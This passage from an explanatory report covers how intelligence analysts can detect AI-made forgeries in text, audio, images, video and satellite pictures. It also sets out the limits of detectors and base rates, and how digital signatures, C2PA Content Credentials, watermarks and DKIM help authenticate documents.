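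More samples can make a large difference. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, asked trained writers and AI models to imitate 50 prize-winning authors in short passages. When the models worked from instructions and examples, expert readers strongly preferred the human imitations. After the researchers trained a model further on one author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI's version, choosing it as closer to the author's style at odds of about eight to one. The median cost was $81 per author. Literary passages differ from office email, and the judges were readers, not forensic examiners. But a forger with a hacked mailbox has both genuine passages to copy and material for the same kind of training. Models released since both studies probably imitate better.

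Authorship tests also have weaknesses unrelated to AI. Two or three sentences contain too few of a writer's habits to measure reliably, and the Benardo emails were short. Translating a text into Russian and back would replace the author's habits with the translator's. If a forger moved a passage that Benardo really wrote into a different message, a test on that passage would still correctly name him. Comparing the message with the genuine emails can reveal the move, if the victims have kept the originals.

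## Detecting synthetic documents, audio and images

Examiners can compare a suspect item with genuine ones, as the UN inspectors did with the Niger papers, or search it for traces of how it was made. Detection software mostly searches for traces, so it can run without a genuine sample. At least one Western government doubted early on that such software worked outside the laboratory.

*Deepfakes and Disinformation*, an assessment by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security for Canadian decision-makers, was originally marked top secret. The redacted release is dated 15 September 2024 but uses information only up to 16 March 2022. The centre's analysts ran publicly available detectors on posts that Twitter had linked to state influence campaigns.

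One detector, which looked for text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, had been 96% accurate in the laboratory. It flagged about 6% of the tweets, but it also flagged roughly the same share of tweets written before GPT-2's release, so most of the alarms were false. An image detector with 92% laboratory accuracy also flagged 6%, mostly drawn or blurred faces. A video detector reported deepfakes in almost every video. The analysts judged that public detectors were "very likely ineffective" in uncontrolled settings. They did not test audio.

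Most results from 2025 and 2026 support that judgement, although both the fakes and the detectors have changed since. Still images are the main exception, because the best commercial tools and large AI models have become much better at detecting fake ones.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 items, of which 1% are forged. Its detector catches 90% of forgeries and wrongly flags 5% of genuine items. It flags 90 of the 100 forgeries and 495 of the 9,900 genuine items, so only about 15% of the flagged items are forged.

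In general, if *p* is the share of items that are forged, *c* the share of forgeries the detector catches and *f* the share of genuine items it wrongly flags, then:

share of flagged items that are forged = *pc* ÷ (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The detector is still useful for sorting. Only ten of the 9,415 items it passes are forged, so a clean result cuts the chance of forgery from 1% to about 0.1%. Its alarms are also much more reliable when analysts already have reason to doubt the items. If they test 200 suspicious items and half are forged, the same detector flags 90 forgeries and five genuine items, so about 95% of its alarms are correct. Nobody knows what share of intelligence reporting is forged, so an agency cannot use the detector's accuracy alone to work out how far to trust an alarm.

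### Paper, ink and scanned pages

An examiner with the original letter can study the paper's fibres and watermark, the chemistry of the ink, the pressure of a stamp and the dents left by writing on the sheet above. A forged signature may show slow, hesitant strokes. West German experts exposed the Hitler diaries as forgeries in 1983, partly because the paper contained a whitening agent that manufacturers introduced only after the war.

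AI does little to defeat tests of paper, ink and stamps, because an image model produces only pixels and the forger still has to find the right materials. A printed signature consists of toner or tiny dots of ink, which a magnifying glass can reveal. But an intelligence service often gets only a photograph or scan and has to look for signs of AI in the image.

*Beyond Natural Images* (Fu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine existing detectors on AI-made and AI-edited pictures of receipts, invoices, newspapers and other documents. Half of the pictures in each test were genuine, so guessing would score 50%. The detectors' average scores ranged from 51% to 70%. A detector the researchers trained on documents averaged 85%, but scored only about 60% on pictures from Google's Nano Banana 2 model.

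The hardest fakes to detect were documents that had been digital from the start, in which AI changed a sensitive field and left the rest of the page alone. A foreign ministry's PDF with one altered date would be this kind of forgery. When Nano Banana 2 made the edits, the detector trained on documents scored exactly 50%. On edits by another model, one existing detector scored 8%, mistaking nearly all the genuine documents for fakes and nearly all the fakes for genuine documents.

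AI-generated documents are hard to detect partly because traces of AI are concentrated around dense text, with few on blank paper, and many detectors examine only the centre of an image. In one study, examining the part of the page with the most text instead raised average accuracy by almost ten percentage points. An analyst testing a scanned letter should therefore run the detector on several parts of the page.

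Examiners can also still compare a suspect document with genuine specimens. In *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, Vinogradov (2026) found that publicly accessible image models could imitate the look of identity documents but not their structural and forensic features, and concluded that the risk of AI fakes passing forensic examination may be overestimated. This finding is less reassuring for diplomatic correspondence, because a ministry's letter has far fewer security features than a passport or identity card.

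### Metadata and AI-written text

A file's metadata may contradict its supposed date. A letter dated 2019 needs explaining if its metadata names software released in 2023. Editing can also leave marks in the file's data. When somebody pastes part of one compressed photograph into another and saves the result, the two areas may show different compression patterns.

Anyone can change metadata with free tools, so contradictory metadata is stronger evidence of forgery than consistent metadata is of authenticity. Missing metadata proves little, since many messaging apps remove it from pictures. Watermarks and signed metadata are harder to alter, but they work only if the maker added them.

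Some text detectors measure how predictable each word is from the words before it, because language models tend to choose likely words. Others learn from labelled examples of human and machine writing. Both need enough text. In the Canadian tests, the GPT-2 detector's laboratory accuracy fell from 96% overall to 92% on the shortest tenth of texts, and tweets were shorter still. *Contextualizing Deepfake Threats to Organizations*, joint advice issued in 2023 by the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA, also warned that such detectors can mistake human writing for AI output. These scores are out of date, as the language models of 2026 write very differently from GPT-2. Text length still matters, though, because a raw report's two-sentence summary of a letter is no longer than a tweet.

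Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not show whether a document is forged, since an honest official may use a chatbot to polish a memo.

### Cloned voices

Tests on speech measure features such as pitch, timing and formants, the frequencies at which a speaker's mouth and throat resonate. Most current detectors are neural networks that learn their own features from many real and synthetic recordings. Researchers usually report the equal error rate, which is the percentage of fakes a detector misses when it is adjusted to wrongly flag the same percentage of genuine recordings. Random guessing gives an equal error rate of 50%.

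A detector's accuracy depends heavily on which program cloned the voice. In *RVCBench* (2026), the error rate of AASIST, a well-known open detector, ranged from 0% on one cloning system to 57% on another. Newer systems are not always harder to detect, as AASIST made fewer errors on what appear to be later versions of three of the systems than on the earlier ones. An agency that does not know which program a forger used cannot tell which error rate applies.

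Detectors are less accurate on recordings from real circulation than on laboratory sets. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) gathered 56.5 hours of audio, 45 hours of video and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible fakes on social media or a checking service during 2024. Three open-source audio detectors had AUCs of 99% or more on their original test sets and between 43% and 58% on the new one. The AUC is the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item, so guessing gives 50%.

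The best commercial audio detector was 89% accurate. This may overstate its accuracy, because the researchers sometimes relied on commercial detectors, along with audible signs, to decide which recordings were fake. Detectors that the researchers had retrained on part of the collection still had weaknesses that matter for intercepted calls. They were about seven percentage points less accurate on languages other than English. Background music, which a forger can add in a minute, lowered accuracy by 18 points, mostly because the detectors missed more fakes.

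### Photographs and video

Every camera sensor has tiny flaws that leave a faint, fixed pattern of noise in its pictures. An examiner who has the camera, or several other pictures from it, can check whether a photograph carries that pattern and whether any area lacks it. Other tests use geometry. In a sunlit scene, straight lines drawn from points on objects through the matching points on their shadows should all meet at one point in the picture, and parallel edges such as the sides of a road should converge consistently. These geometric cues survive copying and compression much better than sensor noise, but they help less when a forger changes one small area of a real photograph and leaves the shadows alone.

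In *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 detectors on 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. The table shows four of the detectors and applies the base-rate calculation to a collection in which 1% of the images are fake.

| Detector | Fakes caught | Genuine photographs flagged | Share of alarms that would be correct |
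|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (general AI model) | 60% | 1.6% | 28% |
| B-Free (image detector) | 36% | 3.1% | 10% |
| UniGenDet (forensic AI model) | 45% | 9.6% | 5% |
| FakeVLM (forensic AI model) | 67% | 49.5% | 1% |

Although FakeVLM caught the most fakes of all 24, it would be the least useful of these four for screening. Gemini missed 40% of the fakes, but its alarms would be more reliable than those in the worked example because it rarely flagged a genuine photograph.

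Running a second detector on the flagged items would remove most false alarms if the two made unrelated errors. In the worked example, a second detector with the same error rates would keep 81 of the 90 forgeries and about 25 of the 495 genuine items, so roughly three-quarters of the remaining alarms would be correct. In practice, different detectors miss many of the same fakes. For 37% of the AI images, at least three-quarters of the 24 detectors classified the image as real.

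Small edits were especially hard to detect. The researchers had the original photographs for 20 of the edited pictures, and in 17 of these pairs, most detectors classified both versions as real. One edited picture, taken from a Chinese news report, had been submitted to prove that a fire hazard was gone. Someone had used AI to remove two parked vehicles, and no detector classified both versions correctly. Because this picture served as evidence of compliance, it is closer to an official record than most public deepfakes are.

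The general AI models may also have had an advantage that they would lack against a secret forgery. The collection consists of fakes that had already been exposed or disclosed, and some may have been in the models' training data. The models could also use information about events. Kimi K3 rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived the wildfire.

Detectors have had more mixed results on political fakes. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 232 images and 173 videos, mostly from the United States, that had spread on social media. The best commercial tool classified 93.5% of the images correctly and missed 5.5% of the fakes. But most of the items were fake, so a program that called every image fake would have scored 86%, and only four of the nine commercial tools beat that score. On video, three commercial tools scored 77%,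 75% and 45%, all below the 81.5% that calling every video fake would have scored.

Lin and colleagues also tested three detectors from Semantic Forensics, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The 2023 advice from the three US agencies had listed the programme among the main detection efforts. The three detectors classified between 81% and 99% of the fake images as real. The programme had ended and its detectors were trained on a narrow range of generators, so the result mainly shows how quickly an unmaintained detector goes out of date. It does not show what classified tools can do.

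The Canadian analysts had judged video the hardest medium, and later results support this. The best commercial video detector that Chandra and colleagues tested was 78% accurate, against 82% for images. *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (2026) used more than 50,000 video clips, including some from TikTok and YouTube. Detectors that had scored up to 99.6% on an older laboratory set did far worse on fakes then trending online. This may be partly because many detectors look for a fake face throughout a clip. Chandra and colleagues found accuracy fell by 31 percentage points when only some of the faces in a video were fake.

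Detection has improved more for images. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) tuned a simple detector better and scored 81% on the images in Chandra and colleagues' collection, 18 points above the method's earlier score. Those images date from 2024, however, and fakes from newer generators may be harder to detect.

### Satellite images

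Detectors built to spot fake faces are of little use on satellite images. *Deepfake Geography* (2025) describes satellite-image detectors trained and tested on about 134,000 real and AI-generated images. Typical signs of AI generation include repeated textures and abrupt changes between types of terrain. These signs are more useful for detecting wholly generated scenes, because a mostly real picture, such as the Tehran Times radar image of the Bahrain base, may show them only around the altered buildings.

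An analyst can often learn more by checking a suspect satellite picture against other evidence about the same place. The picture's stated time and location fix the sun's position, so shadows of the wrong length or direction indicate a false date or an edit. If the picture shows a crater, another satellite's picture from the next day should show it too. Radar satellites can image the ground through cloud and smoke, and they record shape and surface roughness, so damage painted onto an ordinary picture will not appear in a radar image. Comparing images can mislead if much time passed between them, because crews clear rubble and patch runways within days.

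Public test data for edited satellite images are still scarce. *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset* (2026) reports a lack of high-quality data and offers a prototype collection that marks the altered pixels and records how the satellite took each picture. *GDD* (2026), another dataset for finding manipulated areas, followed in November. Until researchers have tested detectors on edited satellite images that have circulated publicly, laboratory scores are a weak guide to how the detectors would perform in a war.

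### How well people do

*Artificial Intelligence, Deepfakes, and Disinformation*, a RAND primer (Helmus, 2022), cited research suggesting that people often did better than machines at spotting deepfakes. This is no longer true for speech, at least in the laboratory.

Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, ran an online game in which 1,768 people judged whether short English recordings were real. The players recognised 71.2% of the fakes, close to the 72.9% in a similar 2021 study, but accepted only 64.1% of the genuine recordings as real, down from 72.7%. A detector running alongside the game was 94.5% accurate. The players had the most trouble with voices from commercial cloning services, catching only 61.3% of them.

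Müller and Choong conclude that listeners have grown more suspicious of real speech. This is plausible, but some of the genuine clips came from a collection newer than the first study, so different recordings may explain part of the change. Players in the game also knew that fakes were present, and about half the clips were fake. An embassy official answering the telephone expects a real caller, and so would probably miss more fakes than the players.

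Listeners with the players' error rates would be very poor at screening. Among 10,000 recordings, 1% of them fake, they would catch 71 of the 100 fakes but also reject more than 3,500 genuine recordings, so only about 2% of the recordings they flagged would be fake. Accuracy rose slightly with practice, from 67% in a player's first five rounds to 71% among those who had played more than 15, then levelled off.

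A review of 56 studies, cited by Müller and Choong, found that people were 55.5% accurate overall at detecting synthetic content across different media. Trained analysts do better when they can look beyond the item itself. Chandra and colleagues searched for original sources, compared clips with full-length recordings and looked for signs of AI, such as lips out of step with the voice. They estimate that human analysts would be at least 90% accurate because members of their team disagreed on fewer than 10% of items. But colleagues with the same training can make the same mistake, so agreement does not establish accuracy.

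### How handling destroys the evidence

Most of these tests need the original file or something close to it, which analysts seldom have. Each step in handling an item removes different evidence.

| What happens to the item | Evidence it removes | What an analyst can still check |
|---|---|---|
| An officer photographs a paper letter | Ink, paper, indentations | Layout, stamps and signatures against genuine letters |
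| Somebody retypes the letter | All image traces and file metadata | Wording, names, dates, reference numbers |
| Somebody translates the text | The author's habits and most signs of AI writing | Names, dates, facts |
| A messaging app compresses a photograph | Metadata and much of the sensor noise | Shadows, geometry, landmarks |
| Somebody plays a recording aloud and records it again | Many traces of voice cloning | What the speaker said, call logs |

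In *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026) built a detector from 36 features of speech. Its equal error rate rose from 9.5% on clean recordings to 23.5% after telephone or platform compression. A simpler version used four measurements of the first formant, the lowest of the voice's resonant frequencies. Its error rate rose less, from 17% to 22.9%, but after compression it was hardly more accurate than the larger detector.

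Abdullah, Khan and Malik (2026), in *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection*, found a similar problem with recordings from real circulation. One detector's error rate rose from 7.5% to 27% under heavy conventional compression. Newer compression methods use a neural network to shrink speech and rebuild it, much as some voice-cloning systems produce speech. Detectors trained to treat traces of this process as signs of a fake often flagged real speech that had only been compressed this way. The error rate of one such detector rose from 1% to 51%, no better than guessing. A service that trusted such a tool could discard a genuine intercept.

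Training can prevent some of this damage. The same researchers trained a detector on matching compressed and uncompressed copies of each recording, and its average error under neural compression was 12.8%, compared with 28.7% for the best existing systems. Re-recording is harder to overcome. In *EchoFake*, Zhang, Huang and Ren (2025) played audio through loudspeakers and recorded it again, and the average accuracy of models trained on existing data fell to 59.6%. A source who plays a "secret recording" from one telephone into another would have the same effect, whether or not he meant to.

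An analyst who pastes only the picture from a post into a report also removes context that can help show it is fake. In Yu and colleagues' tests, 126 of the fakes came from posts or collages with other material around them. GPT-5.6 Sol detected 62% of these when given the whole post and 34% when given only the picture. In one case, cropping removed the watermark of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and in another it removed a caption containing a doubtful claim.

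Once a file has passed through social media, further copying may do little more to hinder detection. Lin and colleagues blurred, rotated and recompressed their political fakes and saw little change in most detectors' performance, probably because the platforms had already degraded the files. But Pirogov and Artemev (2025), in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, started from high-quality fakes and found that ordinary JPEG compression could lower detectors' performance significantly. Together these results suggest that much of the loss in detectability comes from the first copy, so a service gains most by testing a file when it arrives. If the service also keeps the file, analysts can test it again as detectors improve, which they cannot do with a translated paragraph.

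## Digital signatures and provenance standards

The maker of a genuine item can sign it digitally, which lets other people check later who signed it and whether anyone has changed it. Detectors instead look for signs that an item is fake. Better image generators do not weaken the signature check, because it does not depend on how the item looks or sounds.

### Hashes, keys and certificates

A hash function is a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, always gives 64 characters, whether the file is a one-line note or a feature film. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash. If somebody deletes "not" from a cable that reads "The minister does not oppose the deployment",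 a reader who has the original hash can detect the change by hashing the cable again.

A hash alone does not stop a forger, who can calculate a new hash for the altered cable and send both. The reader also has to know who produced the hash. For this the signer creates two linked numbers: a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. Signing software combines the private key with the hash of the message *m*, written H(*m*), to produce a signature *s*:

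*s* = Sign(private key, H(*m*))

The reader calculates the hash of the message that arrived and runs a second calculation:

Verify(public key, H(*m*), *s*) = yes or no

A digital signature passes verification only if the message is unchanged and the signature was made with the matching private key. Working out the private key from the public one would take an impractical amount of computing.

An impostor can still create a pair of keys and claim that they belong to a ministry. To guard against this, an organisation called a certificate authority checks identities and issues certificates, which are signed statements that a particular public key belongs to a named person, company or device. Web browsers use these certificates to confirm that a banking site belongs to the bank. If somebody steals a private key, the authority can revoke the certificate, but this protects only readers who check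 for revocation.

### What a Content Credential records

Content Credentials are digitally signed data attached to a media file to record its provenance, meaning its origin and later handling. They follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others formed in 2021. C2PA (2025) describes the design in a question-and-answer paper.

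The signed record, called a manifest, has three parts. Assertions are statements about the file, for example that a camera created it. The claim gathers the assertions, and the claim signature protects the whole, so changing an assertion breaks the signature. Every manifest must contain a list of actions, such as "created" or "edited", and a "hard binding", a hash that ties the manifest to that file. If the maker worked from earlier files, the manifest lists them as ingredients. An ingredient can be the previous version of a picture, a clip inside a longer video or the prompt given to an AI system.

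The signer is usually a camera, an editing program or a publisher, and the photographer's name need not appear. A program that checks a Content Credential works roughly as follows:

1. It uses the public key in the signer's certificate to check the signature.
2. It traces the certificate back to an authority on C2PA's list of trusted ones.
3. It recalculates the file's hash and compares it with the hard binding.
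4. It reads the time-stamp, which an independent time-stamp authority signs, to see whether the certificate was valid at the time.
5. It may check whether the authority has revoked the certificate, although the standard makes this optional.
6. It reads the manifests of the ingredients to reconstruct the edit history.

A file that passes has not changed since a recognised signer signed it. C2PA stresses that this does not make the provenance data true.

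### One photograph from a camera to a messaging app

Suppose an embassy's defence attaché uses a signing camera to photograph armoured vehicles near a border. The camera hashes the picture, writes a manifest and signs it with a private key stored in the device. The manufacturer's certificate links that key to a genuine camera. *Signing Right Away* (2025), a proposal for more secure cameras, describes this use of certificates and would also have the camera sign details of how it captured and processed the picture.

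At the embassy the attaché crops the picture to show one vehicle more clearly. This changes the pixels, so the camera's hash no longer matches. An editing program that supports the standard checks the camera's manifest, keeps it as an ingredient, adds an entry for the crop, hashes the new file and signs it with the program's own certificate. A colleague can now see that the picture came from a camera and that somebody cropped it. But only the original shows what the attaché cut out, which might change how the picture should be read, for example if the vehicle was parked at the entrance to a military museum.

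The attaché then sends the cropped picture through a messaging app. The app compresses it and drops the manifest, so the colleague receives a picture with no credential. Reattaching the old manifest would not help, because compression has changed the file and the hash no longer matches. Screenshots and most uploads have the same effect, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

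| Result of the check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, from a trusted signer | The protected parts of the file have not changed since signing | Whether the scene is what it seems |
| Valid, from an unknown signer | The same | Who signed it |
| Hash does not match | The file changed after signing | Whether through compression or forgery |
| No credential | Very little | Almost everything |

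C2PA lets readers recover a lost manifest if the publisher has stored a copy in an online repository and has either hidden an identifying mark in the picture or calculated a fingerprint, a compact description of the picture's appearance that stays similar after compression. Readers can use the mark or fingerprint to look up the manifest. Fingerprint matches are approximate, so C2PA recommends that a person review them. An intelligence service would probably want its own repository, because the operator of an outside one could learn which pictures the service was checking. It would be easier for the attaché to send the original file over the embassy's network and keep an untouched copy.

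### Watermarks

An invisible watermark is a pattern of tiny changes to a picture, recording or text that software can recognise. It carries less information than a manifest, but because it is part of the content, it can survive copying that removes attached data. AI companies use watermarks mainly to label what their systems produce. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes Google's method, in which one program adds the mark to a finished picture and another checks for it. Such a mark helped expose the Tehran Times's altered picture of the Bahrain base.

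A forger who expects a picture to be checked may try to remove its watermark. *MarkNull* (2026) reports tests of several removal methods on 20 pictures from Google's Imagen 3. The SynthID watermark survived one of the simpler methods but failed against the stronger ones. The sample was small, and the researchers had to use Google's Gemini chatbot to look for the watermark because Google has not released its detector. Still, the result fits a general weakness described in *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026). Designers build watermarks to survive damage such as compression, but an AI tool that regenerates a picture makes a new one with the same subject, and the watermark may not carry over.

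Text is even harder to watermark reliably. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), warns that paraphrasing can defeat every method of watermarking text and that all of them work less well on short passages. Both problems apply to a translated paragraph in a raw report, since it is short and has been reworded.

Forgers can also choose a tool that adds no mark. In December 2026 the French company Mistral introduced invisible watermarks and signed C2PA metadata for its models' output. *Mistral adds invisible watermarking and signed C2PA metadata* (Williams, 2026) reports that the watermarks and metadata are on by default in Mistral's Vibe app but off by default for developers who use the models through its programming interface. A state with its own model can leave them out.

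Watermarks can also be used to discredit genuine pictures, which Young and colleagues call a reversal attack. For example, a government might take a real photograph of a massacre, make a trivial edit with an AI tool that adds a watermark, and circulate the result as proof that the massacre never happened. The edited copy might then have a valid signature describing it as a photograph and a watermark describing it as AI output. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) examines this conflict. An analyst who finds it should look for the earliest copy, which may have the signature and no watermark.

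### Adoption and official advice

The current version of the C2PA standard is 2.4, from April 2026. Version 2.3, released that January, extended Content Credentials to live video and plain text. C2PA (2026) counts more than 6,000 members and affiliates with working applications. TikTok joined its steering committee in July, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026).

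Apple chose a separate system for the iPhone 18 Pro, announced in September 2026. If the user turns on Reference Image mode, the camera sensor signs the raw picture data. Gregory (2026) explains in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that Apple's servers can later check that signature and sign a viewable version. Every such picture gets the same Apple signature, so the signature does not identify the photographer.

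Credentials are still rare on pictures in circulation. Media Innovation's *来歴情報「C2PA」付き画像は5.8%、生成AI記録ありでも「可能性高い」判定は約4割* (2026) reports that the Japanese company Uravation found C2PA data in 5.8% of 31,734 results from its AI image checker. Another 87.3% had no record of AI generation, photography or editing. People chose to submit these pictures, so the figures may not apply to pictures in general. Among pictures with a record of AI generation, only 39.9% received a high suspicion score based on their appearance, so the records identified many AI pictures that the visual check did not strongly flag.

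The main government guidance is *Content Credentials*, which the US National Security Agency published in January 2025 with the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. The agencies encourage organisations to start preparing, and list government records, archives and satellite imagery among the possible uses. They advise keeping metadata intact from the moment a file arrives, storing originals where nobody can overwrite them, and loading publishers' certificates in advance onto networks without an internet connection. They also warn against automatically distrusting a file without credentials, since its owner may have left them out for privacy or technical reasons.

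A security analysis from April 2026, with one NSA employee among its authors, is much more critical. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, found that versions 2.2 to 2.4 do not achieve their own security goals, and advise against relying on them for journalism or legal evidence. Some of their examples matter directly to an intelligence service:

- Attackers can replace a time-stamp without breaking the signature, and checking programs then display the new date.
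- Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves the location outside the protected part of the file. The researchers changed it, and a checking program displayed the false location without a warning.
- A picture from an Arizona state government pilot passed the check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file.

The researchers note that version 2.3 adopted some of their suggestions and version 2.4 adopted none. C2PA partly addresses the Arizona problem, because an archive can keep a record valid for longer by adding a new time-stamp before a certificate expires. Someone has to do this on time for every file, for as long as the archive keeps it.

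### How a mail server's signature can authenticate a leaked email

Many emails already carry a digital signature, which the sending server adds automatically. Under the DKIM standard, the server hashes the message body and selected headers, such as the sender and date, and signs the result with its domain's private key. The domain publishes the public key in the Domain Name System, and receiving servers use it to detect messages with a forged origin. The signature stays in the message's hidden headers, so anyone with the full message and the right public key can check it years later.

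DKIM became a tool for authenticating leaks. In 2016 WikiLeaks published emails stolen from John Podesta, Hillary Clinton's campaign chair, and its pages show whether each email's DKIM signature is valid, according to cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, Cryptography Engineering (2020).

In October 2020 the New York Post published material from a laptop said to belong to Hunter Biden, whose father, Joe Biden, was then running for president. It included an April 2015 email from Vadym Pozharskyi, an adviser to the Ukrainian gas company Burisma, that discussed an introduction to Joe Biden. The Daily Caller, a US news site, asked the security researcher Robert Graham to test the email. The email's digital signature was valid, so the message had passed through Google's mail servers and nobody had altered it since.

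That result did not show who sent the email, because a person who has broken into an account can send properly signed mail from it. It also could not show whether the introduction took place, and Lead Stories' *What 'DKIM' Verification Of Hunter Biden Email Proves* (2020) warns against reading too much into the result. It did not authenticate the rest of the laptop's contents either. The Washington Post later had Green and another expert, Jake Williams, examine a copy of the drive. They found that other people had written files to it before and after the first newspaper stories, as emptywheel's *What That Report Purportedly Authenticating the Hunter Biden Laptop Really Said* (2022) recounts.

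DKIM would have been useful against a composite such as the Benardo emails, because adding Tim Maurer's sentences to a message from Benardo would have invalidated its signature. But at least one of those texts reached the Americans without headers to check. A thief who wants to plant a false email can pass on only the text and claim that the headers were lost.

The check may also become less useful. According to Willison in *Ok Google*, Green wants Google to change its signing keys often and publish the old private ones. Anyone could then forge a signature on an old email, which would protect theft victims from having their private mail authenticated. Investigators would also lose this evidence unless they could prove they held the message before Google published the key.

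### Why signatures rarely help with an adversary's secrets

In the earlier example of a letter in which a deputy minister agrees to sell missile parts, the ministry may well sign its documents electronically, but its staff check those signatures inside their own network. To check one, a foreign intelligence service would need the signed file, the ministry's certificate and good reason to believe the certificate was genuine. A source who photographs a printout supplies none of these. Most real secret papers would also reach the service without them, so the missing signature is almost no evidence that the letter is forged.

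A case officer could photograph a forged letter with a signing camera, and the image would pass every check because the photograph itself is authentic. The same problem arises when somebody photographs a fake picture on a screen. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* uses depth to distinguish a real scene from a flat display, but this does little to authenticate a document, since paper is also flat. Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper does not specify whether the company's fraud checks look for photographs of screens.

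Stolen or misused keys create a worse problem because they give a fake a valid signature. The photographer Adam Horshack showed that a Nikon Z6 III could be made to sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but Golaszewski and colleagues found that one of Adobe's checking tools still reported the signature as valid months later. Another tool rejected it, but neither tool mentioned the revocation. The risk is greater on a classified network with no internet connection, because the standard's method for checking revocation is an online query. Analysts there must rely on status information the signer attached or on updates that somebody carries in.

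Even when the key is uncompromised and the check is honest, verifying a signature can only identify the signer. If the Tehran Times had signed its altered radar picture, the signature would have confirmed that the newspaper published it, which nobody disputed. A hostile ministry could also write and sign a false document to mislead an intelligence service, and the signature would still be valid.

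Signing can also put sources at risk. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) describes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS, in which a film-maker installs editing software that asks for her name, email address and country, and later wants to leak footage anonymously. An agent has even more reason to avoid leaving a record of this kind. Apple's shared signature reduces this danger, although developing the picture still requires sending it to Apple's servers.

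### Why states should sign their own messages

These objections are much weaker when a government signs its own cables, orders and public statements. It controls the private keys, knows the intended recipients and can give them its public keys in advance, in person if necessary. It can also sign nearly everything, so a missing signature is informative.

Suppose a foreign ministry's partners receive 10,000 messages in its name, 100 of them forged, and the forgers cannot produce valid signatures. If the ministry signs 6% of its genuine messages, about the share of pictures with C2PA data in Uravation's figures, then 9,306 genuine messages and 100 forgeries arrive unsigned. About 1% of the unsigned messages are forged, roughly the same share as among all the messages. If the ministry signs 99.9%, about ten genuine messages arrive unsigned along with the 100 forgeries, so an unsigned message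 is about 91% likely to be forged.

When someone impersonating Marco Rubio left voicemails, a minister's staff who were used to receiving signed confirmation from the State Department could have asked for it before entering the call in their records, without having to judge the voice. A signature would not have stopped the impersonator from leaving the voicemails. Signing the text of a cable would also protect it after it left the sending network. A secure network can confirm which embassy sent a message, but that assurance may not stay with a copy that somebody forwards, prints or files. Anyone with the signed file can check it again later.

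Public statements also need signing because politicians and governments can exploit the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. Signed footage makes that harder, at least when the dispute is about whether somebody altered the file. 小寺 (2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義*, writes that C2PA's purpose is shifting from exposing fakes to proving that material is real, and discusses the wartime experience of Ukraine's public broadcaster. British and Canadian cyber agencies have urged organisations to make the origin of their public information easier to trace, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Agencies Push for Digital Trust Amid AI Era*.

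Governments can protect cables and orders with ordinary digital signatures now, without waiting for C2PA to mature. These signatures already work well for text, and PDF files have supported them since 2000. Content Credentials are more useful for photographs and video, where a reader also wants the edit history.

Signing also has drawbacks. Staff would trust a signed order more readily, so a thief with an embassy's private key could do more damage than a forger with stolen letterhead. The ministry would have to keep keys in secure hardware, revoke them quickly and make every recipient check for revocation. Signatures would also help to authenticate leaked cables, as DKIM did with Podesta's emails, so a ministry could no longer plausibly call a genuine cable a forgery. It could limit this by publishing only the public keys for public statements and keeping those for secret cables inside its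 own network, though some of the secret-cable keys would probably leak in time. Destroying or publishing old private keys would not suit an archive, which has to be able to show decades later that a cable is the one the embassy sent.

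## How analysts judge sources that may be deceiving them

Few stolen documents carry a digital signature that a foreign analyst can check, and most arrive as a photograph, a summary or a translation. The analyst has to judge such a document from its content, the person who supplied it and the route it took. Intelligence services have rules and worksheets for this, nearly all written before generative AI.

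In an invented example, a one-page memo, apparently from a defence ministry, orders the state railway to have 40 trains ready by 1 May to carry an armoured brigade to the eastern border. In mid-March a railway clerk photographs the memo and gives the picture to an American case officer. A week later a liaison service reports that the ministry has ordered trains for a move to the border.

### What the US directives require

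Under ICD 206, the US sourcing directive, the analyst cites both reports in endnotes, each with a source descriptor. ODNI requires the descriptor of a secret source to come from the original report. An analyst who changes "a clerk with indirect access" to "a railway official" must flag and explain the change. The endnote for the liaison report names only the country that sent it, so a reader cannot tell whether that report's source had seen the same memo.

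The directive's best protection against circular reporting is the source summary statement, a short passage on the sources as a whole, including which ones meaningfully corroborate or contradict one another. Here it might read, "Two reports mention the trains, but both may come from one document." ODNI "strongly encourages" these statements but does not require them.

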